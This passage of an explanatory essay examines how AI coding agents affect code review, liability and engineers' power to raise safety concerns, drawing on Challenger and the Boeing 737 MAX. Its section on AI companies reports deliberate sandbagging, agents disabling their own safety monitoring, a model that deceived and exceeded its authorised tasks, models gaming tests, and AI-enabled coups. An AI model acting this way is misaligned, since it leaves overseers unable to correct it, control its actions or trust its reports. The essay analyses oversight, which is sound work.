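Knowledge of this kind seems to matter more inside companies than in open-source projects. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 changes from two of one large company's code repositories, the AI reviewers' results fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source programs. To find the others, a reviewer had to know the project, look at other files or run the program. The lower share of visible bugs explained about a fifth of the decline. Across the open-source tests, the AI reviewers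 opened the faulty file 96% of the time but identified the bug only 56% of the time.

AI reviewers can make code review more thorough. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp by fetching about 25 old web pages from an internet archive and running the new code on them. It found that the code worked for only two of the nine livestream pages it tried, a flaw that other models had missed. A human reviewer could have done this, but few would have spent an afternoon on it. Compared with people, AI reviewers were relatively better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems, and relatively worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

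The combined figure of 82.1% for using both assumes that the human and the AI review the change without influencing each other. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-generated reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save time, because the reviews had drawn their attention to other things. A company that wants an independent human judgement should probably ask for it before showing the reviewer what the AI found.

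### Who is responsible for unread code?

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* uses StrongDM to examine what happens when code that nobody has read causes harm. If an access system lets in a thief because of an error no person ever saw, the victim might blame the engineers who designed the software factory, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. Product liability, professional licensing and warranties developed on the assumption that somebody had looked at the work.

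The victim's difficulty is probably smaller than this suggests. A court could hold the seller responsible without finding anyone who had read the code, and companies have long sold programs containing open-source components that their own staff never examined. Deciding what counts as reasonable care may be harder. A company that doesn't read the code in its security product may look negligent if most competent companies still do, but normal if most have stopped, even though its product is no safer.

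Customers also have trouble judging the product before anything goes wrong. A vendor can truthfully tell them that agents wrote it, other agents tested it on copies of the customer's services, and its satisfaction score passed the threshold. But as Stanford Law School points out, buyers and auditors have no standard for what score is high enough. Contracts don't help either, because vendors still use the disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed the code. A confident vendor could instead guarantee a certain score or range of scenarios, but insurers have no model for pricing that risk, and investors might see the guarantee as an unnecessary liability.

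Responsibility also affects how much care people take. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 448 developers at Microsoft. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf, while those who found a task demanding were more willing to let AI make the decisions. The survey can't establish causation, but it suggests that developers are most tempted to hand over judgement on difficult work, where a second opinion may be most valuable. It also suggests that holding someone responsible could counteract this.

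### Middle ways and what they cost

A company could require a named person to explain each change before it goes into use. She would have to say, without asking the agent, why the change was needed, what depends on it and which of its assumptions could turn out to be false. Reviewers would then discuss those reasons with her, and one who asked why the six hours started with the prescription might find the error in a minute, without reading any code.

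If each explanation took 15 minutes, the factory that merged about 35 changes a day would need almost nine hours of explanation, more than one engineer's working day. Jiang and Lysenko estimate that the factory's agents cost about $17 per merged change on one busy day, not counting the automatic checks. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, each explanation would add $25, more than doubling that cost.

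The rule could also become a formality. The reviewer who approved 502 changes had the power to refuse them, and a named person under pressure can learn to repeat the agent's summary. To check whether that person understands the changes, the company could occasionally insert a faulty one, as Oertel and colleagues did in their experiment, and see if they object. Without a test like this, the company knows only that the person has signed, though few engineers would enjoy being tested and managers could easily misuse the results.

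Horthy and Osmani would have people make most of the judgements before an agent starts, by agreeing on what the product should do, how its parts fit together and how the program should work. Osmani argues that reading a 200-line plan is much quicker than working out the same decisions from 2,000 lines of finished code. The planning stage is also a better time to notice a missing requirement, because nobody has built anything yet. But even a good plan leaves the agent some decisions, and Osmani still reads some of the finished changes.

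Another option is to keep human review only where mistakes are dangerous. Osmani would let agents work unattended when a check is fast, needs few resources and is hard to pass with faulty work, for example when an agent corrects one kind of untidy code each night. He would keep people in charge of logins, billing and any interface that other companies depend on. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that their results support unattended operation only for small changes with minor consequences. If one change in ten needed a 15-minute explanation, these explanations would take less than an hour a day at the patching factory.

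The saving depends on how much of the software counts as dangerous. In the patching factory, 77% of the agents' merged changes altered code that users install. If all of these needed an explanation, the explanations would still take almost seven hours a day. Someone also has to sort the changes correctly, and one that looks harmless can break something important elsewhere. The automatic checks should also count as dangerous, since every unattended change relies on them. The factory's maintainer seems to have seen the agents' instructions the same way, because he made all 16 changes to them himself.

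Any of these rules will make a company depend on particular people again. A company that bought agents mainly to produce more has reason to object to the delay. One that bought them to depend less on its engineers has a further reason to object, because the rule works only if the company keeps someone who would be hard to replace.

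## Who can raise a safety concern, and who is heard?

An engineer who has to approve each change can protect people only if she can judge whether the change is dangerous and has enough standing that her company will hold it back when she objects. Coding agents could leave her knowing less about the system, which would make it harder for her to judge the danger. They could also make her easier to replace, which would give the company less reason to listen to her.

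### Knowing and being heard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, discusses the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) covers an airliner that crashed twice. Between them they provide an example of each combination:

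- **Able to judge, and heeded.** Engineers who worked on the shuttle's booster rockets once brought about a two-month delay to a launch.
- **Able to judge, but not heeded.** The same engineers advised against launching Challenger in cold weather, and managers overruled them.
- **Heeded, but unable to judge.** The chief project engineer of the 737 MAX had the authority to reject its new flight software, but he approved it without fully understanding it.
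- **Neither.** Airline pilots had no say in approving that software and could not have objected to it, because Boeing had removed it from their manual.

AI coding could make the third combination much more common. Suppose a manager at the hospital asks an engineer before each release whether she has any concerns, and would gladly delay the release if she did. Agents have rewritten the dosing program since she last read it, so she truthfully says no. Her manager may take this as a sign that the release is safe. Protecting her from retaliation would not help, because she lacks time to study the program.

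### Why people stay silent

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Managers take complaints more seriously when they know that people may leave if ignored. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

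Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in a 2000 article that employees often know about a problem but don't tell their superiors, usually because of how the organisation is run rather than because they are timid. Managers who fear criticism, or who assume they know best, tend to centralise decisions and offer few ways to report problems. Employees then learn from each other's experience that speaking up is useless or dangerous.

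Amy Edmondson, a management researcher, defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or ask a naive question without suffering for it. In a 1990s study of hospital nursing units, she found that the better-led units recorded more drug errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. By the same reasoning, if a software team reports no concerns about its agents' code, the code may be good or the engineers may be unwilling to speak up.

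### Bargaining power and the power to refuse

Ignoring an engineer can be expensive if she is hard to replace. Suppose a release is worth $50,000 a week, and the only engineer who knows the system refuses to approve it until someone spends two weeks investigating a possible danger. The delay would cost $100,000. If she would resign over being overruled, and a replacement would need ten weeks to learn the system, overruling her would cost $500,000. The company should therefore investigate even if her manager doubts that the danger exists.

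If good records and coding agents would instead let a colleague take over in a week, overriding her would cost only $50,000. A sceptical manager would then override her, even though her concern is as sound as before.

This suggests the hypothesis that when a company reduces its dependence on its engineers, it also reduces their power to object, whether or not anyone intended this. The effect also depends on how easily the engineers could find other work. Vaughan notes that specialisation makes it hard for many engineers to change employers, which ties their loyalty to their current one. For example, an engineer may be the only person who understands a rocket's joints, but few other companies need that knowledge.

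A licence can also support a refusal. If only a licensed person may approve the work, she can say that signing would put her licence at risk, and her employer cannot give the job to someone without one. Programmers never gained this protection. Ensmenger and Aspray write that an association of machine accountants launched the first certificate in business data processing in 1962, but that more academic groups ignored it. Thousands of experienced programmers rejected schemes that required a degree or formal mathematics, because those requirements would have excluded them. People did not agree on what made a good programmer, or even on who was qualified to decide.

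Most programmers therefore have no professional licence to back them when they refuse to approve a release. Their bargaining power has come from being scarce and able to leave, and coding agents may reduce both.

### Challenger: doubts without numbers

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the joints between each booster's segments would not seal properly in the cold. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), but Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F (2°C) at lift-off. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

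A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken rules and knowingly taken a risk to keep to the schedule. Vaughan began with the same view but abandoned it when she found in NASA's records that actions the commission called violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, a manager had repeatedly waived a launch restriction that NASA imposed after serious O-ring damage. The commission thought he had ignored the restriction, but a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and accepted an exception.

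Vaughan calls the engineers' gradual acceptance of O-ring damage the normalisation of deviance. When a flight came back with a damaged O-ring, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. After the next successful flight, that decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that the risk was acceptable.

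Strong words had also lost their force. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that the booster joints could cause a catastrophe. But "catastrophe" was one of NASA's official categories for the effects of failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. Engineers and managers spoke of having "a bad day" when they wanted to alarm each other.

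During the discussion before the launch, NASA asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concerns. In his account for the Online Ethics Center, he recalls saying he could not, because he had already shown all his data and had been trying to get more since October. His general manager gave him a scolding look. Managers could cite a small-scale test that showed no leaks at 30°F.

Reports of doubts also lost detail as they moved up the organisation. At the lowest level of NASA's pre-launch review, people argued all day over thick packages of charts, but the top level received two pages and had ten minutes. The safety staff depended on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious. Cost and schedule affected what got attention, too. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive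 booster.

Boisjoly objected that Vaughan made the engineers "sound like puppets". He has a point, because some people did resist. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. The engineers also disagreed among themselves, so the dispute was not simply between managers and engineers. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the discussion, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch, which hid this disagreement.

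A programmer who is uneasy about agents' code may face the same demand for numbers. If 99.9% of simulated runs would satisfy the user and the last 50 releases went well, few managers will delay the next one because the design seems fragile to her. However, software is much easier to test than a booster. Boisjoly had waited months for data, while the programmer could have an agent build a test the same afternoon. She can also reverse many bad releases, but not harm they have already caused, such as an overdose.

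Thiokol's engineers also had long experience with the joints and could say what worried them, but an engineer who has not read the code may not have a specific worry to test.

### Boeing: engineers who answered to the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking of Boeing's designs to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but their duty was to represent the FAA.

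Some representatives raised concerns about the safety of MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could disrupt it, and in 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns and that the representative did not tell the FAA about them. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, although not all such omissions broke a rule. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but these findings rest largely on Boeing's own documents.

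A whistleblower gave the committee a survey that Boeing had conducted in November 2016, in which more than 520 people from its certification unit took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% understood how to report pressure, but 29% worried about what would happen if they did.

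These figures cover Boeing's representatives in general, so they do not show that anyone pressed the people who worked on MCAS to keep quiet. People who had felt pressure may also have been more likely to respond. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. Some of the pressure came from colleagues. In HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, an employee complains that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing".

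Boeing did not always act on warnings from senior managers. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, asked the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were bypassing procedures. Pierson later testified that he said the armed forces would stop in such a situation and was told, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early. The committee found no evidence that the problems he reported contributed to either crash.

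MCAS has more in common with agent-written software than the O-rings do. Much of the danger came from the decision to rely on one sensor and from assumptions about how pilots would react, so checking the code against its specification would probably not have revealed it. However, Boeing's representatives could have gone to a regulator, while no regulator approves each release of most commercial software. MCAS also had human designers, some of whom noticed its weaknesses as they worked. If an agent had chosen to use a single sensor, perhaps nobody would have thought to ask about it.

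### Does being hard to replace help?

Neither case tests the hypothesis about bargaining power directly, and some of the evidence from Boeing counts against it. In September 2018 the Renton factory was so short of staff that Boeing had rehired about 600 retired employees, mostly mechanics and inspectors. The shortage should have put workers in a strong position, but when some groups asked about pausing production, managers refused outright because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price. An engineer has to be harder to replace before her company will give way on a concern that is more expensive to act on.

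The engineers' union SPEEA (2024) alleges that Boeing managers retaliated against two FAA representatives who insisted on re-examining earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787. One of them quit. This is the union's side of a dispute, but if it is accurate, the representatives' expertise and official role did not protect them.

Scarcity gave programmers power in the 1960s, when they could "vote with their feet" over their working conditions, as Ensmenger and Aspray put it, but the history doesn't show that they used that power for safety. Meta's employees were facing layoffs when they petitioned against the recording of their work, yet they won the right to pause it. Workers who are individually replaceable may therefore still be heard if they act together. A direct test of scarcity's effect would compare how often objections delayed a release when they came from engineers who knew a system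 equally well but differed in how easily the company could replace them.

### How dependence on experts can hide faults

NASA's safety staff rarely heard about a problem unless the engineers considered it serious, and the booster engineers had come to accept the damage. An indispensable programmer can hide faults more deliberately, by leaving her code undocumented, dismissing a colleague's questions or blocking a repair that would embarrass her. Her company may not dare to overrule her. Her bargaining power makes her more likely to get her way, whether or not she is right.

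Standard procedures make it easier for others to notice a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) praises the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme for recording the reason behind every technical requirement. Someone who wants to challenge a decision there does not have to rely on the person who made it. If the hospital had kept such a record, a new pharmacist could have learned why the limit was six hours and objected when the reason no longer applied.

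AI could also let people examine software they cannot read. Reuters journalist David Shepardson quotes an FAA employee who found it a challenge to be "an equal match with Boeing" in meetings. Such an employee could now ask an AI agent what a program does when a sensor fails, and have it run a simulation to check the answer. A nurse could do the same with the dosing program. They would need access to the code, but not an engineer's permission to ask about it.

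Outsiders with AI could still misunderstand what they read. The Challenger commission had only three months, so its members searched an enormous archive by keyword and took some documents out of context. Vaughan collected more than 122,000 pages and spent years on them. An AI agent could read those pages much faster, but, like the commission, it might take "waive" in its ordinary sense instead of NASA's technical one.

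An agent also cannot examine something its user has never heard of. FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had just approved a more powerful version.

### Independent authority

In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, after foam damaged its wing during launch. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers refused because they had decided, without adequate data, that the damage could wait until after landing. The investigators found that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had removed the "hands-on systems knowledge" that safety oversight had depended on. NASA had also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. It made these changes for efficiency, so a company could lose both the knowledge and the checks without any wish to control its engineers.

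The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that decisions about safety requirements should belong to an independent technical authority that does not have to worry about cost or schedule. It noted that the Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that decides independently whether US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. These rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

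These records are impressive, but the board chose its examples because they were successful. Air Force and commercial rockets may also have differed in design, age and budget, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap. The checkers also had advantages besides independence, since the Aerospace Corporation employed about 2,200 technical staff and had its own laboratories. A software company that appointed an independent reviewer who did not know the system would have to heed someone who could not judge it.

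The Navy's reactor programme also teaches that when nobody disagrees with a decision, managers must examine it critically themselves. A software manager could apply this rule to any large release that nobody had questioned.

### Protected reporting

NASA already had an anonymous system for reporting safety problems, yet the Columbia investigators found that staff still struggled to get dissenting opinions to senior managers. Regulators can have the same difficulty. In a survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report problems. However, *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* reports that only a quarter of the more than 7,000 recipients responded.

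Boeing offers some evidence that reform can help. In June 2020 it announced a central unit to investigate complaints of undue pressure, and two months later the FAA proposed to fine it $1.25 million for allegedly exerting such pressure. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* gives the results of surveys from before and after these changes, which we can compare with those from 2016:

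| Boeing survey | Perceived undue pressure | Feared the consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | 44% | 37% |
| 2022 | just under 14% | 24% |

The 2022 survey went to just over 1,000 engineers, and 71% responded. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran it for Boeing, said that about 20% of employees at any large multinational typically fear retaliation, so Boeing was close to normal by then. But 45% of respondents thought that interference by managers had not changed, and the surveys may not have asked exactly the same questions. In the FAA's 2021 survey, 35% reported concerns or experiences suggesting that Boeing did not support their independence.

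Even if the improvement was real, we cannot tell what caused it, because the reporting system, the threat of fines, the publicity and a stricter regulator all came within a few years. The FAA also complained in 2021 that Boeing was replacing experienced representatives, who had left during the pandemic, with younger ones who lacked the expertise. The newcomers might have felt less pressure partly because they found less to object to.

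Better survey results did not prevent mistakes in the factory either. In January 2024 a door panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Fortune (2024) reports that bolts were missing after repairs at Renton, where Pierson had asked for a pause.

Later that month, the engineers' union proposed a reporting programme run jointly with Boeing and the FAA. According to SPEEA (2024), Boeing's counterproposal would have severely restricted the programme and limited outside oversight of the company's existing "Speak Up" system. If only the employer sees the reports, it can decide which concerns go further. A software company could instead send copies of reports to a safety committee with outside members.

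### A say in how tools arrive

Engineers could also help decide how their company introduces coding agents. They might negotiate which parts of a system need a human reviewer, how many changes one person may approve in a day, and who can stop a release. These rules would give reviewers time to understand the code and the authority to object to it.

The closest evidence comes from Noble's comparison of factories in Kongsberg and Lynn. Operators in Kongsberg, whose union had a formal say over new technology, could edit programs for safety, while those in Lynn could not. But the comparison covers only two factories, in very different countries, and doesn't show which had fewer accidents.

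A company could collect better evidence by recording every objection to a release and its outcome, starting before it introduces agents. If the number of objections then fell, it could plant a few faults to find out whether the code had improved or the engineers had stopped noticing problems. The test would also show whether managers had stopped acting on the faults engineers found.

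## What is happening inside the companies that build AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI use coding agents to build their next AI models, so their engineers' understanding of the code matters to people outside the two companies. A fault in the code that trains a model can change how the model behaves wherever people use it, and a fault in the code that tests or monitors models can keep the company from noticing the change. The engineers who could recognise such faults are therefore part of the safety system, even if their job titles don't mention safety.

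The agents may also cause harm deliberately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It considers the possibility of "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. Each piece of work might look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block a harmful action, but a reviewer who does not know the system will struggle to tell sabotage from a clumsy fix. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

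### How much of the code does AI write?

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines in production and is probably too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line and some of the code not attributed to Claude came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders estimate the share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an October article on Anthropic's share filing, also gives 90%.

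Earlier claims overstated how much code AI was writing. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of only a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was nearer 50%. The evidence about OpenAI is more anecdotal. Nolan (2026), in *engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported leading engineers' statements to that effect in January, and Lopopolo's team wrote no code by hand, but we can't infer the company-wide share from either.

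The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the amount of code still matters for review. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need a whole working day to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer adds protection beyond human review.

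It is harder to find out how much the engineers still understand. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting that was causing the crashes. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days. The engineer presumably learned the cause, but not the other things about the system that a search of several days would have taught them.

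Some Anthropic employees say they have become less aware of their own work or of their colleagues'. One told colleagues that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another missed the small favours that people used to ask of each other, which had created "a little mutual awareness". Reviewers need this awareness to know whom to ask about an unfamiliar part of the system. Anthropic selected these remarks, so we cannot tell how common such experiences are, but it had no commercial reason to publicise its staff's confusion.

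Agents can also do safety research that people would not have had time for. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. To find out why, the company would need someone who understood the experiments well enough to question them.

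### What could outsiders check?

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report twice, with very different access each time. In the first review, published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

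The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent, but Anthropic's staff had chosen the evidence and kept the underlying material. The internal version still changed the reviewers' view, because it included examples, missing from the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

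For the second, METR had far more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on staffing, computing and AI use. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

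Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, because a description of how to speed up AI research would help anyone who wanted to do it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation but wants Congress to obtain the full report.

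In this case, Anthropic's staff had the relevant knowledge, as did a handful of visitors for a few weeks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very unsure what to make of it.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report are both defensible, but only the private one shows how close the company thought AI was to doubling the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

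METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The review may have prompted this statement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

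Outsiders can sometimes find a weakness without deep access. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anyone who knows how to read a survey could have seen those flaws, but they couldn't have judged from it whether the monitoring code works.

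### Are employees still heard?

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

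Jain had a test result measured against a standard the company had already accepted, which Boisjoly lacked on the night before the Challenger launch. We can therefore learn little from her case about an engineer who merely finds a design worrying. Her case also depends on the tests being sound, and models can learn to behave well when they recognise a test. The company lost less by the decision than it could have, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

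There are other signs that warnings have an effect. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the companies had struggled to contain or control these models in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

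OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The article is good evidence that employees are afraid, but weaker evidence that managers ignore their fears. Its sources are anonymous, and people who are content with how their company handles risk have less reason to talk to a journalist. The sources also disagree with each other, so executives could not satisfy all of them. Leaders at both companies have expressed similar concerns in public. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". These employees seem to have been able to speak up, but they doubt that they can change the decision,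 which is harder than raising concerns.

Employees could become more important to safety oversight if AI companies adopt a proposal now under discussion to keep their strongest models for internal use. Customers and independent researchers would then be unable to find faults by using the models, so employees would be almost the only people who could notice them.

### When leaders need fewer people

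In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. A general needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and he fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems loyal to him can do those jobs, he no longer needs their cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with the takeover of a country, which they think the head of an AI company could attempt.

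The same reasoning applies to lesser abuses, such as hiding a bad test result. Leaders of an AI company need people to build, test and run its models, and those people can refuse, resign or tell someone outside. As AI takes over their work, fewer people have to agree to a decision, and fewer find out about it.

Suppose 100 people have to know about a concealed test result, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only ten people have to know, the chance falls to 18%. Real colleagues influence each other, so the first figure is probably too high, but a report is still clearly less likely when fewer people know.

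In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. This supports the claim that AI companies depend on their staff. It also shows that employees do not necessarily use their power for oversight, because here they used it to overrule the board that was supposed to supervise Altman.

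AI systems might refuse too. Anthropic makes an argument very like Davidson's in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself asks. A model that reliably did this would be a better safeguard than 100 people with a 2% chance each. It would also be present for every task, and nobody could pressure it by threatening its career.

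But the company that the model is supposed to restrain also trains it, and could train a version without these scruples. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this, including the risk of hidden loyalties. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice, so a thousand of them may offer no more protection than one. Claude may refuse to help with wrongdoing, but the January constitution tells it to rule out, at least for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement may be wrong and society has no procedures for handling such reports. Those are good reasons, but they mean that people still have to do the reporting.

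The argument also depends on AI doing more without people than it can now. Anthropic reports that its staff still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. As long as they do, automation may make the remaining employees more important, because ten people who each understand a large part of the system could have more power to block decisions than 100 who each understood a little.

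### What the law adds

California is one of three American states with laws that affect safety oversight at AI companies. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so internally. If AI takes over part of that job, fewer people will have these protections, although California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a crime.

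New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. If a company's staff cannot tell that its monitoring has failed, the company may therefore report nothing and still comply with the law.

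Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor could ask for the raw evidence that METR lacked in October, and the company could not refuse to be audited.

All three laws depend on somebody being able to recognise a danger. METR needed eleven weeks and wide access to study one question at one company, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to three. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that a model may score well only because training taught it to do well on the test. An auditor in 2028 may have to rely on explanations from the company's engineers, who may themselves have asked Claude. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's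 review of the misalignment assessment, which is a sensible extra check but not an independent one.

The laws can still help before anyone solves this problem. A developer that expects an audit has a reason to record why it made its decisions and to keep people who can explain them. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for the few who do understand to speak up. It would also be useful to learn that a developer cannot produce anyone who can explain its monitoring code.

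### Is there a control motive here?

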